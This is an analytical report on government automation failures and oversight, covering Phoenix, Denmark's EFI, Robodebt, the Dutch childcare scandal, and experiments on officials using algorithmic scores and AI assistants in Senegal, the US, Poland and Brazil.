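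An office can train new collectors in a few years, but they could not easily have fixed these entries, because nobody had recorded the information properly. To correct an entry, somebody has to establish that the debt existed, that the person listed owed it and that it had not expired, which probably costs more than DKK 123.

The number of people in debt to the Danish state has fallen from more than 1.1 million in 2023 to 687,000, according to B.T.'s *Knap en halv million færre har gæld til det offentlige* (2026), but unpaid debt still totals DKK 164 billion. The fall does not by itself show that collection has recovered, because writing off debts also lowers the number of debtors, much as deleting ration cards raised the share of linked cards in Jharkhand.

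### Would the software have failed anyway?

Phoenix would probably have failed even if every adviser had stayed. The 55 departments that kept their advisers also had to use it, and pay errors increased across all departments. In 2017 the auditors examined seven departments, including two that did not rely on the Miramichi centre, and all seven had significant difficulties with Phoenix. The auditors could not compare the backlogs of departments that did and did not rely on the centre, because the government had only begun to collect figures for the 55 departments that spring. The project could also have used the knowledge of the 800 remaining advisers, but the executives largely failed to ask for it.

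The cuts made the failure worse. Inexperienced advisers worked more slowly, as the figures from before the launch show. The cuts also made it harder to go back to the old system. In January 2016, officials told other departments that one reason not to delay the launch was that they did not have enough money or pay advisers to keep the old system running. Two weeks later, Gartner advised running both systems in parallel, which would have needed even more people.

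The Danish evidence points more strongly to bad software. If Accenture was right that nobody could repair EFI, keeping more collectors would not have saved it, though they might have noticed sooner that debts were expiring and could have done more of the work by hand after the shutdown. In Indiana, the new staff's inexperience contributed to the system's failure, but the recession and IBM's poor performance came at the same time. Dreyer blamed both the policy and the company, and the evidence does not allow a more exact division of blame.

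| | Indiana | Canada | Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced staff | Call-centre recruits replaced caseworkers | 1,200 adviser posts became 460 | Dismissals, number unclear |
| From launch to stopping the system | Under three years from the contract | Still running; replacement due by 2031 | Two years |
| Hiring back | Some remaining staff burned out and left | About 1,400 people added or planned within 16 months | Unclear |

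Canada gives the best evidence on how long expertise takes to rebuild. Miramichi had finished hiring in January 2015, so by July every adviser had been there for at least about six months. Each was still handling 18% fewer employees than advisers had before the move, using the same old software. Replacing the staff therefore took much less time than replacing their expertise. The difference is hard to estimate because staff who joined after the launch had to learn the job on a system that often gave no reason for its rejections.

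Canada's repair might have been slow even with better management. The health department in the Australian state of Queensland launched a faulty payroll system for 78,000 employees in March 2010. It had a full recovery plan within four months, while Canada still had no comprehensive structure for the work after 16 months. But Queensland needed more than 1,000 staff and contractors and over C$1.2 billion, and still had problems in the eighth year.

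Many of the staff in Canada's rebuilt pay workforce are temporary. Canadian HR Reporter's *Feds extend 800 term contracts* reports that the government extended the contracts of 750 to 800 people at the pay centre, mostly advisers, to handle an expected wave of retirements and layoffs. Those contracts end in late December 2026, before any department moves to Dayforce.

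## Australia and the Netherlands: oversight after a welfare scandal

Canada's payroll software and Denmark's debt collection system failed because they did not work as officials had intended. Australia's system for recovering welfare overpayments, known as Robodebt, largely worked as designed, but its method was unlawful. The 2015–16 federal budget introduced it to save A$1.2 billion, according to *How rebuilt institutions can prevent another Robodebt*, a summary of research at the Australian National University. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, counts 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people. Refunds, cancelled debts and settlements have since come to about A$2.4 billion, twice the planned saving.

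### A year's pay divided by 26

Centrelink, the government's benefits office, pays by the fortnight and reduces the payment if the recipient earned money in that fortnight. The tax office's records often covered a whole year. Robodebt divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other half. She earns nothing while on benefit and reports this correctly. Her A$13,000 for the year averages A$500 a fortnight, so the software counts A$500 as undeclared income for each fortnight she claimed. Suppose instead that a man is out of work for half the year without claiming, then claims benefit for the other half while secretly earning A$1,000 a fortnight. Under a simplified version of the real rule, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar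 earned above A$100 a fortnight.

| | Woman who reported honestly | Man who hid his earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings over the year | A$13,000 | A$13,000 |
| Real earnings per fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Earnings the software assumes | A$500 | A$500 |
| Debt under averaging | A$2,600 | A$2,600 |
| Real debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

The two have the same yearly income, so averaging gives the same result for both. The method works only for people whose earnings are steady. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on the method for the official inquiry, points out on the blog Austaxpolicy that steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. Carney notes that the departments already held data showing that many recipients' incomes were unstable.

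### From data match to debt notice

Centrelink had compared its records with tax data long before Robodebt, but compliance officers decided what a mismatch meant. They checked each file, about 20,000 a year, according to the inquiry's findings as quoted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). An officer who looked at the woman's payslips would have seen that they stopped before her benefit began.

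Robodebt removed the officer from the process and automated every step from the calculation to the debt notice. Recipients had to deal with an online system and prove that they did not owe the money, although the law required the government to prove that they did. For many, this probably meant finding payslips from years earlier.

Carney puts the new rate at 20,000 debts a week. Checking them all at the old pace would have taken about 52 times as many officers, so the government could not have kept the checks without losing much of the savings.

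Ministers maintained that the system had not changed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, wrote in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017) that the calculation was the same but the information going into it was different. Officers had based the calculation on evidence of what people earned each fortnight, while the software based it on an assumption about those earnings.

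### Legal advice that stayed in one department

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, established who had known about the legal problem. Two departments shared responsibility for benefits. The Department of Social Services (DSS) made the policy, and the Department of Human Services (DHS), now Services Australia, ran Centrelink.

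DHS drew up the main features of the scheme in June 2014 and told DSS about them in October. According to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, DSS asked for legal advice and was told in November that averaging did not accord with the law. The broadcaster SBS reported from the hearings that DHS sought legal advice three times in 2015 but never explicitly asked whether averaging was lawful. At the hearings, Holmes observed that DSS had advice on the matter and had not given it to DHS.

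When people began to question the scheme's legality, DSS lawyers produced a second opinion that accepted averaging as a "last resort". According to Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*, this opinion cited no legislation or case law and contradicted the 2014 advice. The department used the opinion to assure the Ombudsman that the scheme was lawful, and the Ombudsman's April 2017 report on Robodebt did not discuss lawfulness.

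The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its findings in March 2026 (*Operation Myrtleford*, 2026). It found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, according to *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), a statement by Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament. It found that a former deputy secretary of DSS had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, and that a former general manager at DHS had intentionally misled DSS officers in 2015 while they were preparing a submission to Cabinet.

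### 210 rulings that nobody published

People could appeal to a tribunal, which ruled against Robodebt in about 210 cases. The government did not appeal any of these rulings. The tribunal's first level heard cases in private and did not publish its reasons, but an appeal would have led to a public hearing. The Royal Commission found that the government deliberately avoided appeals because losing one would have undermined the whole scheme. Centrelink kept sending the same notices to other people after claimants won their cases.

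Carney, who sat on the tribunal and ruled against the scheme, estimates that only one debt in 2,000 reached it. Niu suggested that digitised administrations might absorb complaints while the harm continues, and the unpublished rulings are a clear example.

Outside overseers had other chances to stop the scheme. According to the Royal Commission, the Ombudsman's office left strong powers unused and kept its doubts about legality out of its reports. Carney adds that parliamentary committees lacked the expert submissions and staff to find the legal flaw. The Federal Court ruled against averaging in November 2019. The government settled a class action in 2020 and reduced every debt based on averaging to zero, according to a summary by the financial regulator APRA, *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024).

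The Royal Commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent by the beginning of 2017. Figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) show 220,439 reviews before then and 928,751 afterwards, so about four in five came after the problems were apparent.

### Missing expertise or ignored expertise

One explanation for Robodebt is that the government no longer had enough people who understood the benefits system. The 2015–16 budget capped the federal workforce at roughly its 2006–07 size, and departments relied heavily on contractors, labour-hire staff and consultants. A 2021 Senate inquiry concluded that the cap and the outsourcing had weakened the public service.

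Andrew Podger, a former senior public servant who advised the Robodebt Royal Commission, recommended rebuilding high-level expertise in social security policy. The Department of Human Services (DHS) did not have the policy knowledge that the Department of Social Services had, which may be why DHS never asked the right legal question.

But DSS had the correct answer in November 2014, before the budget that launched the scheme, and tribunal members repeatedly reached the same conclusion. A shortage of experts does not explain why officials kept the advice from another department or misled the Ombudsman. The evidence that officials ignored what they knew is much stronger than the evidence that they lacked expertise.

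The ANU researchers found that central departments had demanded savings almost every year for three decades. A department that only delivers services can meet such demands by becoming more efficient or by checking claimants more strictly, so DHS proposed more checks. Staff cuts may have made automation more attractive, but showing this would require yearly figures on the number of compliance officers and what they could check.

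### "Must" becomes "may"

The next failure was under way before the Royal Commission reported. It involved the Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises Australians on unemployment benefit who don't apply for jobs or attend appointments as required. Private companies under government contract supervise about 70% of people in the main employment programme and record missed requirements. Someone who repeatedly misses requirements enters a "Penalty Zone", where the next one missed costs a week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. The third cancels the payment, and the person must wait four weeks and apply again.

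Until April 2022, the law said that an official "must" impose the penalty if the person had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" so that officials could consider whether cancelling was appropriate, for example when someone missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon.

According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), nobody changed the software afterwards. When an official recorded that a person had no reasonable excuse, the software immediately cancelled the payment, without the official considering whether to cancel it. This made 985 cancellations unlawful between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, affecting 964 people. According to the Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), 46% of them were First Nations people, who made up 16% of those using the employment service.

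The automation saved very little work. There were fewer than two cancellations per working day nationwide, and an official was already examining each case for an excuse. Asking that official one more question would have taken a few minutes, but would have helped only if officials were willing to depart from the system's usual outcome.

### Two teams and a wrong assumption

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which had drafted the change, said it had intended only to bring the law into line with existing practice, so it planned no new procedures. Its policy team thought the lawyers understood how the automation worked, while the lawyers thought the policy team understood what the new wording meant. The lawyers told the Ombudsman that they had never designed the wording to support automated decisions. Together, the two teams knew enough to see the problem, but they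 never combined what they knew.

Services Australia, whose officials made the decisions, came close to finding the problem. When it received the draft in April 2021, it asked what removing "must" would mean and said a meeting was "critically important". DEWR replied that processes would stay the same, and the Ombudsman found no record of further concerns.

Later checks could not catch the error either. DEWR tested whether the software followed the department's rules, but the Ombudsman could not establish that anyone had compared those rules with the new law. In its quality checks, Services Australia looked for unlawful decisions, but its staff assumed the automatic cancellations were lawful.

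External lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. The department took almost six weeks to request formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations in July. If the cancellations were evenly spread over time, about 350 came after the lawyers' warning. The Ombudsman criticised DEWR for leaving job seekers to bear the risk while it decided what to do.

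By December 2025 DEWR had repaid 604 people A$872,964, an average of about A$1,445. The Ombudsman called the process unfair because people who wanted further compensation had to find old records, even though the government had made the mistake. Robodebt had shifted the burden of proof in a similar way.

### Private companies as decision-makers and checkers

Outsourcing both weakened and strengthened oversight of the framework. The private employment companies made decisions that could eventually lead to someone losing their income, and officials reversed many of them on review. The Ombudsman found that DEWR did not take corresponding action against the companies. DEWR rated the companies' performance as "moderate" on criteria for which it had too little data.

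Outside firms also found faults that the department had missed. After the lawyers' discovery, DEWR hired the consultancy Deloitte to examine the computer system. Deloitte reported in June 2025 that the system was increasingly unstable and that it could not give assurance that the decisions were sound. The review compared Australia with New Zealand, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden, none of which relied on high levels of automation for this work (InnovationAus' *Australia's automated compliance tech a global outlier*).

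A department can reasonably hire specialists for an occasional review, but DEWR also needed permanent staff who understood both the law and the software. The drafting of the 2022 change suggests it had too few of them or did not involve them. The Ombudsman's reports do not compare DEWR's staff before and after automation, so they cannot show whether it lost such people or never had them.

### A promised law, three years on

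In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations, some only in principle. The Commission had recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Under it, people would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain in plain language where they used automation, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The Commission also recommended a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions for technical faults and unfairness.

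A year later, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) listed both as "Ongoing". The Attorney-General's Department published a consultation paper that month and received more than 40 submissions. Carney criticises the paper for hardly considering who would monitor and enforce the rules. The government did not return to the subject until July 2026, when it gave the Attorney-General the task of developing a framework (iTnews, *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*).

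By September 2026 there was still no such law. That month the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill, described in her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), that would require agencies to disclose where they automate decisions, let a person override high-risk ones, and give people a fast review. Private members' bills rarely become law without government support. Australia set up an AI Safety Institute in 2026 to work with departments on their use of AI, but Carney finds its enforcement powers unclear.

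### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit. For years it treated parents who had made small mistakes, such as leaving out a signature or a minor payment, as if they had committed fraud, and demanded all the money back. It also used a machine-learning model to choose which claims to check, and the model's score depended partly on whether a parent had Dutch nationality. The scandal affected tens of thousands of families, some of whom lost their homes. The government resigned over it in January 2021.

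As in Australia, the agency had expert advice from its own staff. In 2017 one of its lawyers wrote that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but managers did not follow this advice. The courts also accepted the strict repayment rule for years. Carney, citing the legal scholar Maarten Bouwmeester, lists other reasons the controls failed, including opaque algorithms, complicated appeal procedures, too little legal aid and strong political pressure to be strict with claimants.

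### Three algorithms out of nine

The Netherlands Court of Audit, the country's supreme audit institution, had already begun to examine government algorithms when the government resigned, and it published its first report on them, *Understanding algorithms* (2021), less than two weeks later. The auditors could analyse the algorithms they examined and concluded that these were not "black boxes". They also warned about dependence on vendors. In one case, the responsible minister had no information about an algorithm's quality and referred the auditors to the supplier (Netherlands Court of Audit).

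The auditors turned their method into a public framework that lists risks and the questions to ask about each. INTOSAI Journal's *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms* reports that the court was working with the government's internal auditors and with professional bodies for accountants and IT auditors, who wanted to audit algorithms but lacked methods.

In 2022 the court applied the framework to nine algorithms, and three met all the basic requirements (Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022)). The other six had weaknesses such as poor control over performance, possible bias, and the risk of data leaks or unauthorised access. The state secretary for digitisation promised to work with the agencies on the faults. Nine cases are too few to judge the government as a whole, since even if the auditors had picked them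 at random, the result would be consistent with a true pass rate anywhere from about 7% to 70%.

The government opened a public register of algorithms in December 2022. Two years later, the court surveyed 70 government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems they were using or had used, including 167 experiments (DataGuidance's *Netherlands* (2024)). Only about 5% of the systems were in the register, and the law did not yet require agencies to list them.

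Dutch government organisations had at least 120 AI systems in regular use, according to NL Times' *Government organizations use at least 120 AI systems, risks often unclear* (2024). At nine a year, the Netherlands Court of Audit would need more than 13 years to audit them all, so it depends on agencies to do most of the checking themselves. The same article reports that for almost half of the systems, the organisations had paid little or no attention to the risks.

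### Capacity or paperwork

The scandals have strengthened outside oversight more clearly than the agencies' own. Dutch auditors now have a method they have tested on working systems. In Australia, a 2025 law requires agency heads and their staff to assist the Ombudsman and widens the office's access to records. The Royal Commission's findings suggest that more powers may not be enough, since the Ombudsman did not use all the powers it had in 2017. But in 2025 the office stated plainly that the cancellations were unlawful, the kind of conclusion it had left out of its Robodebt report.

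A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024. Its members must identify and report systemic problems, and it is supposed to publish significant decisions (Attorney-General's Department (2024)). By July 2025 it had published 104 social security decisions, equal to about 2% of the 4,358 cases it had finished by the end of June. That could be enough to expose another Robodebt if the tribunal publishes the important decisions, but outsiders have to trust it to choose them.

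Progress inside the agencies is harder to judge. Services Australia reports that it has carried out 25 of the 26 recommendations that concern it, according to the Department of Social Services' *Reforms repairing Robodebt wreckage*. These include better staff feedback and clearer rules on debt recovery, which could help officials notice and report mistakes, but the count does not show whether they now do.

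In one case, the response to the scandal delayed a safeguard. The 2022 law that changed "must" to "may" also required the head of DEWR to issue rules protecting job seekers who use digital services. DEWR drafted the rules but postponed them after the Royal Commission reported, so that they would match the promised government-wide framework. By August 2025 neither the rules nor the framework existed. The Ombudsman pointed out that DEWR could have issued the rules and amended them later.

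More than two years after the Royal Commission's report, the government introduced another system that staff could not correct, a tool that decides how much home support older Australians receive. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reports that assessors could not override it for most of a year, even when they believed the result was wrong. The government allowed overrides only after complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and a revolt in the Senate, and only for results that were "clearly incorrect".

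## Experiments on officials who work with algorithms

Australia's home-support assessors eventually gained permission to override their tool, but such permission helps only if officials can tell when the software is wrong. Case studies rarely show whether they can, because nobody knows what the same officials would have decided without the software. Experiments come closer to showing this, but two of the largest, both in Senegal's tax administration, reached opposite results.

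### Who picks the better audit?

Senegal's tax inspectors used to choose which firms to audit by rules of thumb, such as skipping firms with low turnover. From 2018 a risk score picked about half of the cases. Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues explain how they built it in *How to target enforcement at scale?* (2022). The score compared each firm's tax returns with customs records, government payments and reports from trading partners. It gave up to ten points for a discrepancy, depending on its size, and one point for an anomaly, such as a profit margin far below that of similar firms. The researchers chose the weights by judgement and added up four years of scores. Inspectors submitted their own choices first, and the researchers then added the highest-scoring firms in each tax centre. The 2019 programme covered 1,298 firms in seven centres.

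Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, compared audits picked by an algorithmic score with audits picked by inspectors. Inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits the score picked. Those audits also detected 47% less evasion, were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. In 2022, with incomplete data, the researchers found no significant difference in the amounts that audits recovered. The abstract of an earlier version of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, by Bachas and colleagues, reported a shortfall of 89%. World Bank reviewers later re-ran the study's code and reproduced every table and figure in the main text (Reyes Retana and Smith (2026), a review also titled *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*). This confirms the calculations but cannot show whether the tax offices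 recorded every audit.

The two findings may overlap, because skipped audits detect no evasion. Suppose inspectors carried out 80% of the audits they selected themselves and 63% of those selected using the score. If every completed audit found the same amount of evasion, the difference in completion rates alone would reduce detected evasion by 21%. With rates of 40% and 23%, the reduction would be more than 42%, which is nearly the whole 47% gap. How much of the gap comes from choosing the wrong firms therefore depends on how many audits inspectors completed overall.

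### Better judgement or less effort

Inspectors could tell which cases they had not picked themselves, because their spreadsheets marked these as "New methods", a label that also covered a few desk audits that the researchers had picked at random. The head of the tax administration urged staff to work through all cases in a set order, but the researchers could not enforce this, and inspectors' pay did not depend on it. If inspectors put less work into the computer's cases, the score would have looked worse than it was. The International Growth Centre's *Intelligent taxation and AI* attributes the result mainly to problems of implementation, and adds that firms rated the audits selected by the score less positively.

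Bachas and colleagues give more weight to the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the limits of the data. Some evidence supports them. In the 2022 results, the score was more likely than inspectors to uncover evasion among the roughly 28% of taxpayers with customs or payment records, and less likely among the rest. Inspectors may have known things about the rest that were in no database. The researchers also estimated that a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately.

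The score also treated low declared sales as a warning sign, while the firms inspectors chose declared 53% more turnover on average. A small firm that hides 30% of its CFA 100 million in sales conceals CFA 30 million, whereas a large one that hides 10% of CFA 1 billion conceals CFA 100 million. A score that ranks firms by how suspicious they look will pick the small firm, even though auditing the large one would bring in more money.

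Hiding how each case was selected would test whether inspectors found less in the score's cases because they put less effort into them. If they still found less, the score must have selected worse firms to inspect.

Other tax authorities have had better results from software. In Italy, according to the International Growth Centre, replacing the least productive 10% of audits with cases chosen by a trained algorithm raised detected evasion by 38%. In Paraguay, an algorithm for customs inspections raised the share of inspections that found fraud from 18% to 73% while cutting full inspections by about 70%. Officials who used to find 18 frauds in 100 inspections would now find about 22 in 30. In one Indian state, software identified fake firms accurately, but the money collected did not rise significantly because the audit teams lacked the time and resources to follow up.

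### Valuing houses in Dakar

The other Senegalese experiment concerned a property tax of 8.6% of a home's yearly rental value, with a lower rate for part of the value of owner-occupied homes. Officials seldom know that value, since most rental agreements in Dakar, the capital, are informal. Between 2021 and 2023 the tax administration sent 268 temporary employees to register properties, after four days' training. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods with about 41,600 properties into two groups. In one, staff asked occupants about the rent or made their own estimate. In the other, they entered 18 features visible from the street, such as the type of fence, and a formula calculated the value without showing it to them. The researchers also tested a simpler version without the staff's descriptions:

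ln(value) = constant + β × ln(built area) + γ × number of floors + neighbourhood effect

The built area came from satellite images. The researchers fitted the formula to licensed property assessors' valuations of 4,916 homes. They then compared all three methods with the assessors' valuations of 2,289 properties, using tests designed to avoid judging the formula on homes used to fit it.

| | Staff judgement | Formula with staff's descriptions | Formula without them |
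|---|---|---|---|
| Average error compared with staff judgement | | 45% smaller | 56% smaller |
| Average spread of tax rates around the median | 143% | 60% | 46% |
| Tax rate on the cheapest fifth of homes (law: 4.4%) | 3.8% | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Tax rate on the most expensive fifth (law: 8.6%) | 1.7% | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Staff valued expensive homes far too low, and bribery does not seem to explain it. Knebelmann and colleagues showed 166 staff a photograph of an expensive house, when nobody stood to gain from a low answer. On average, the staff valued it at 31% of the assessors' figure. In the field, staff undervalued expensive homes whether or not they had met the owner. They also valued the same houses about 31% lower when the owner was described as retired rather than employed, apparently out of a sense of fairness.

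The field staff also gave too little weight to size. Doubling a home's built area raised the assessors' valuations by about 43%, other things being equal, but the field staff's by only about 28%.

The formula did better without the staff's descriptions because some were wrong. Wall cladding caused the most trouble, since staff had to choose between six categories that take expertise to tell apart. The simpler version still used the assessors' count of floors, but the main results held when the researchers left building height out.

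The assessors saw the homes only from the outside, and a single assessor valued each one. Any bias they shared would affect both the formula and the benchmark used to judge it. Formulas based on owners' and tenants' own estimates predicted values less well, but still generally beat staff judgement.

The formula did disadvantage the poorest owners. It overvalued the cheapest fifth of homes by a little over 20%, while staff undervalued them by 17%. To avoid overtaxing these owners, Knebelmann and colleagues suggest letting staff value the cheapest fifth and using the formula for the rest. The administration could first use the formula to identify roughly which homes are the cheapest.

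### Where the expertise was

The inspectors were experienced officials doing a complicated job, while the valuers were temporary workers with four days' training. The software also differed. The Dakar formula learned from thousands of correct answers. The risk score relied on general principles, because Senegal had few digitised audit results and there is no evidence of what unaudited firms hid.

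Dakar's formula therefore still relied on experts. It applied the judgement of a few assessors, who charged ten times the field staff's daily fee, to tens of thousands of homes. As rents change, the administration will need new valuations to check whether the formula is still accurate. If it stops paying for them, it will lose the ability to check, even though no permanent official has left.

Complaints would be a poor substitute. Only about 4% of properties led to a visit, complaint or appeal. These were 1.3 percentage points more common in neighbourhoods where the formula was used, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the size of the bill. Owners seem to have reacted to how much they owed, and people whose homes the staff had badly undervalued had no reason to object.

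### Do officials defer to machines?

Senegal's inspectors were reluctant to act on the computer's choices. Automation bias is the opposite tendency, in which officials accept such choices too readily. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands, the first with 605 participants, the second with 904, and the third with 1,345 civil servants. Participants made a hypothetical decision about school teachers, with advice that conflicted with other evidence. Some believed the advice came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert.

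None of the three experiments found that people followed the algorithm more than the human expert. In the second, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not do this. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the then-recent childcare benefits scandal had made them more alert to discrimination.

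These results do not show that officials catch bad advice, because they could be equally gullible towards software and human experts. The participants also had no queue of cases and, unlike Telangana's officials, faced no extra paperwork if they disagreed with the advice.

An accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides better evidence from real work. Child welfare staff there who screen reports of abuse and neglect see a score that estimates the risk to the child, and a technical fault caused the software to show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had information about the report, so they could notice that the score did not fit. The study covers one county and one fault, but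 it shows that officials can catch errors in a system they did not know was faulty.

### Rules that require a human

Governments often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to review the result. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some stress that officials are free to disagree with the algorithm, and others demand that officials' involvement be "meaningful". Green cites research suggesting that people do this review badly, often accepting wrong advice and rejecting good advice. Green also argues that the policies give a false sense of security, which lets agencies adopt flawed software and leaves frontline staff to take the blame for its mistakes.

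Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to present evidence that the proposed form of human review works, before adopting it. The public could then examine the case and reject it. The proposal is consistent with the evidence from Allegheny County that review sometimes works, because an agency with screeners like those could run a test to show that their review works.

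An experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre supports Green's first objection. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. The professionals followed a discriminatory AI as often as one designed to be fair. Most worked in personnel departments or banks, so officials might behave differently, but their task was much the same as the one oversight rules give officials.

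The two studies involved different kinds of error. A screener can see that a low score doesn't fit an alarming report, but a loan officer cannot tell from one reasonable-looking refusal that the software refuses one nationality more often than another. Finding that pattern requires comparing hundreds of decisions, which a rule that sends every case to a reviewer does not provide for. In Dakar, involving staff made the formula's results less accurate, which is a further reason for caution.

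### Three months with an AI assistant

Bainbridge argued that operators lose skills they no longer practise. No published study appears to have tested this by comparing officials' unaided judgement before and after they began to rely on software. The best-known measurement of this kind of skill loss comes from medicine.

During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. Some use AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a tool at the end of 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without AI afterwards. The share in which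 doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The doctors may have found fewer adenomas for reasons other than lost skill. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so tired doctors might have missed more. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, less often than they had unaided before it arrived. The AI may not have fully made up for lost skill, or the doctors may have been busier or the patients healthier. The study had no centres without AI, so it cannot separate these explanations. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect grows or practice reverses it.

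The study is a reason to test officials, but not a basis for predicting how much skill they would lose. Doctors have to spot a growth in a moving image within seconds, while a benefits officer has more time and relies largely on knowledge of rules, which may fade more slowly than visual skill. But the doctors still did some examinations unaided, whereas Brazil's caseworkers never see most of the claims that INSS's software decides.

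An agency could measure this more cleanly than the hospitals did by introducing software in randomly chosen offices and testing staff in every office on the same past cases with known answers, before the change and a year later. Staff in Dakar took a test of this kind, using photographs, but only once.

### Faster work after a 20-hour course

Staff can also gain skills when their office adopts AI. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Gomes, 2026) describes two internal control units in Brazil's Federal District, one in the health department and one in the economic development department. These units check officials' conduct, so helping them work faster could increase oversight. Gomes ran a 20-hour course at the government's training school, in five classes. It covered how generative AI produces text, how to write prompts, the risks of using it and what data protection law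 forbids. Staff used the free versions of commercial tools and loaded the relevant laws into customised assistants.

The health unit took an average of 17.9 days to process a case in 2023 and 18.2% less time in 2024. Many of its staff had trained in health, although the work required legal reasoning. At the economic development unit, processing time fell by half in 2025 and the number of technical reports rose by 85%. The unit issued 286 formal recommendations to managers.

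Gomes argues that lack of training, rather than technology, was holding these units back. The two cases cannot establish this, since staff received the training and the customised assistants together and there was no comparison unit. A decree had also created the health department's office for these cases at the end of October 2023, just before the improvement. The baseline year was unusual too, because in August 2023 an emergency team rushed through a batch of cases that were about to expire. Gomes discloses having designed the method, taught the course, managed both units and signed the health unit's report. The government's case-management system recorded the processing times, so they are harder to distort than a manager's impressions.

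Gomes reports gains in speed and output. On mistakes, Gomes cites the health unit's statement that nobody reported any problems with AI, and the economic development unit's rule that people must check every AI-assisted draft in three steps before issuing it. But a reviewer who misses an invented legal citation would not report it. The course covered such errors, and staff may well have become better at spotting them, but confirming that would require a test with known mistakes.

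Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with 44 doctors in Pakistan, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73%, against 85% for the others, so training had not made them immune to bad advice. Some of the gap may come from losing good advice on three cases rather than from trusting bad advice. A third group working without AI would have shown how much.

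The Brazilian units could easily do something similar. If a manager slipped 20 drafts with known errors into a month's work and the three-step review caught 16, the unit would have a first estimate of how well it checks AI. With only 20 drafts, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%, so the manager would have to repeat the test. Doing so every few months would also show whether reviewers were improving with experience or starting to trust the drafts too much.

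## The United States and the United Kingdom: generative AI and technical staff

Two small units in Brazil's Federal District learned to use generative AI from a manager who had designed the course. The American and British governments are introducing it across whole departments, often with few people who understand how it works. But generative AI could make up for some of the missing expertise, because it can read program code, compare it with the law and check case files, none of which the software in most of the earlier cases could do.

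### A system nobody understood

In *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, an essay for the Niskanen Center, a US think tank, Pahlka (2024) describes helping California's unemployment agency during the pandemic. A handful of its 5,000 staff knew how individual pieces of its computer systems worked, and nobody knew how the pieces fitted together. Far more people understood the tender for a replacement, which the agency had been preparing for eleven years.

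Generative AI could help such an agency by explaining in plain language what each part of the code does and pointing out rules that no longer match the law. It might have caught the outdated penalty rule in Australia's software or sped up the analysis of Phoenix's custom programs in Canada.

The agency would still need access to the code, which a supplier may own, and the right to give it to a model. It would also need staff who know the programme. A model might identify two meanings of *afastamento* on Brazil's maternity form, but somebody with authority has to decide which meaning the law requires and order the change.

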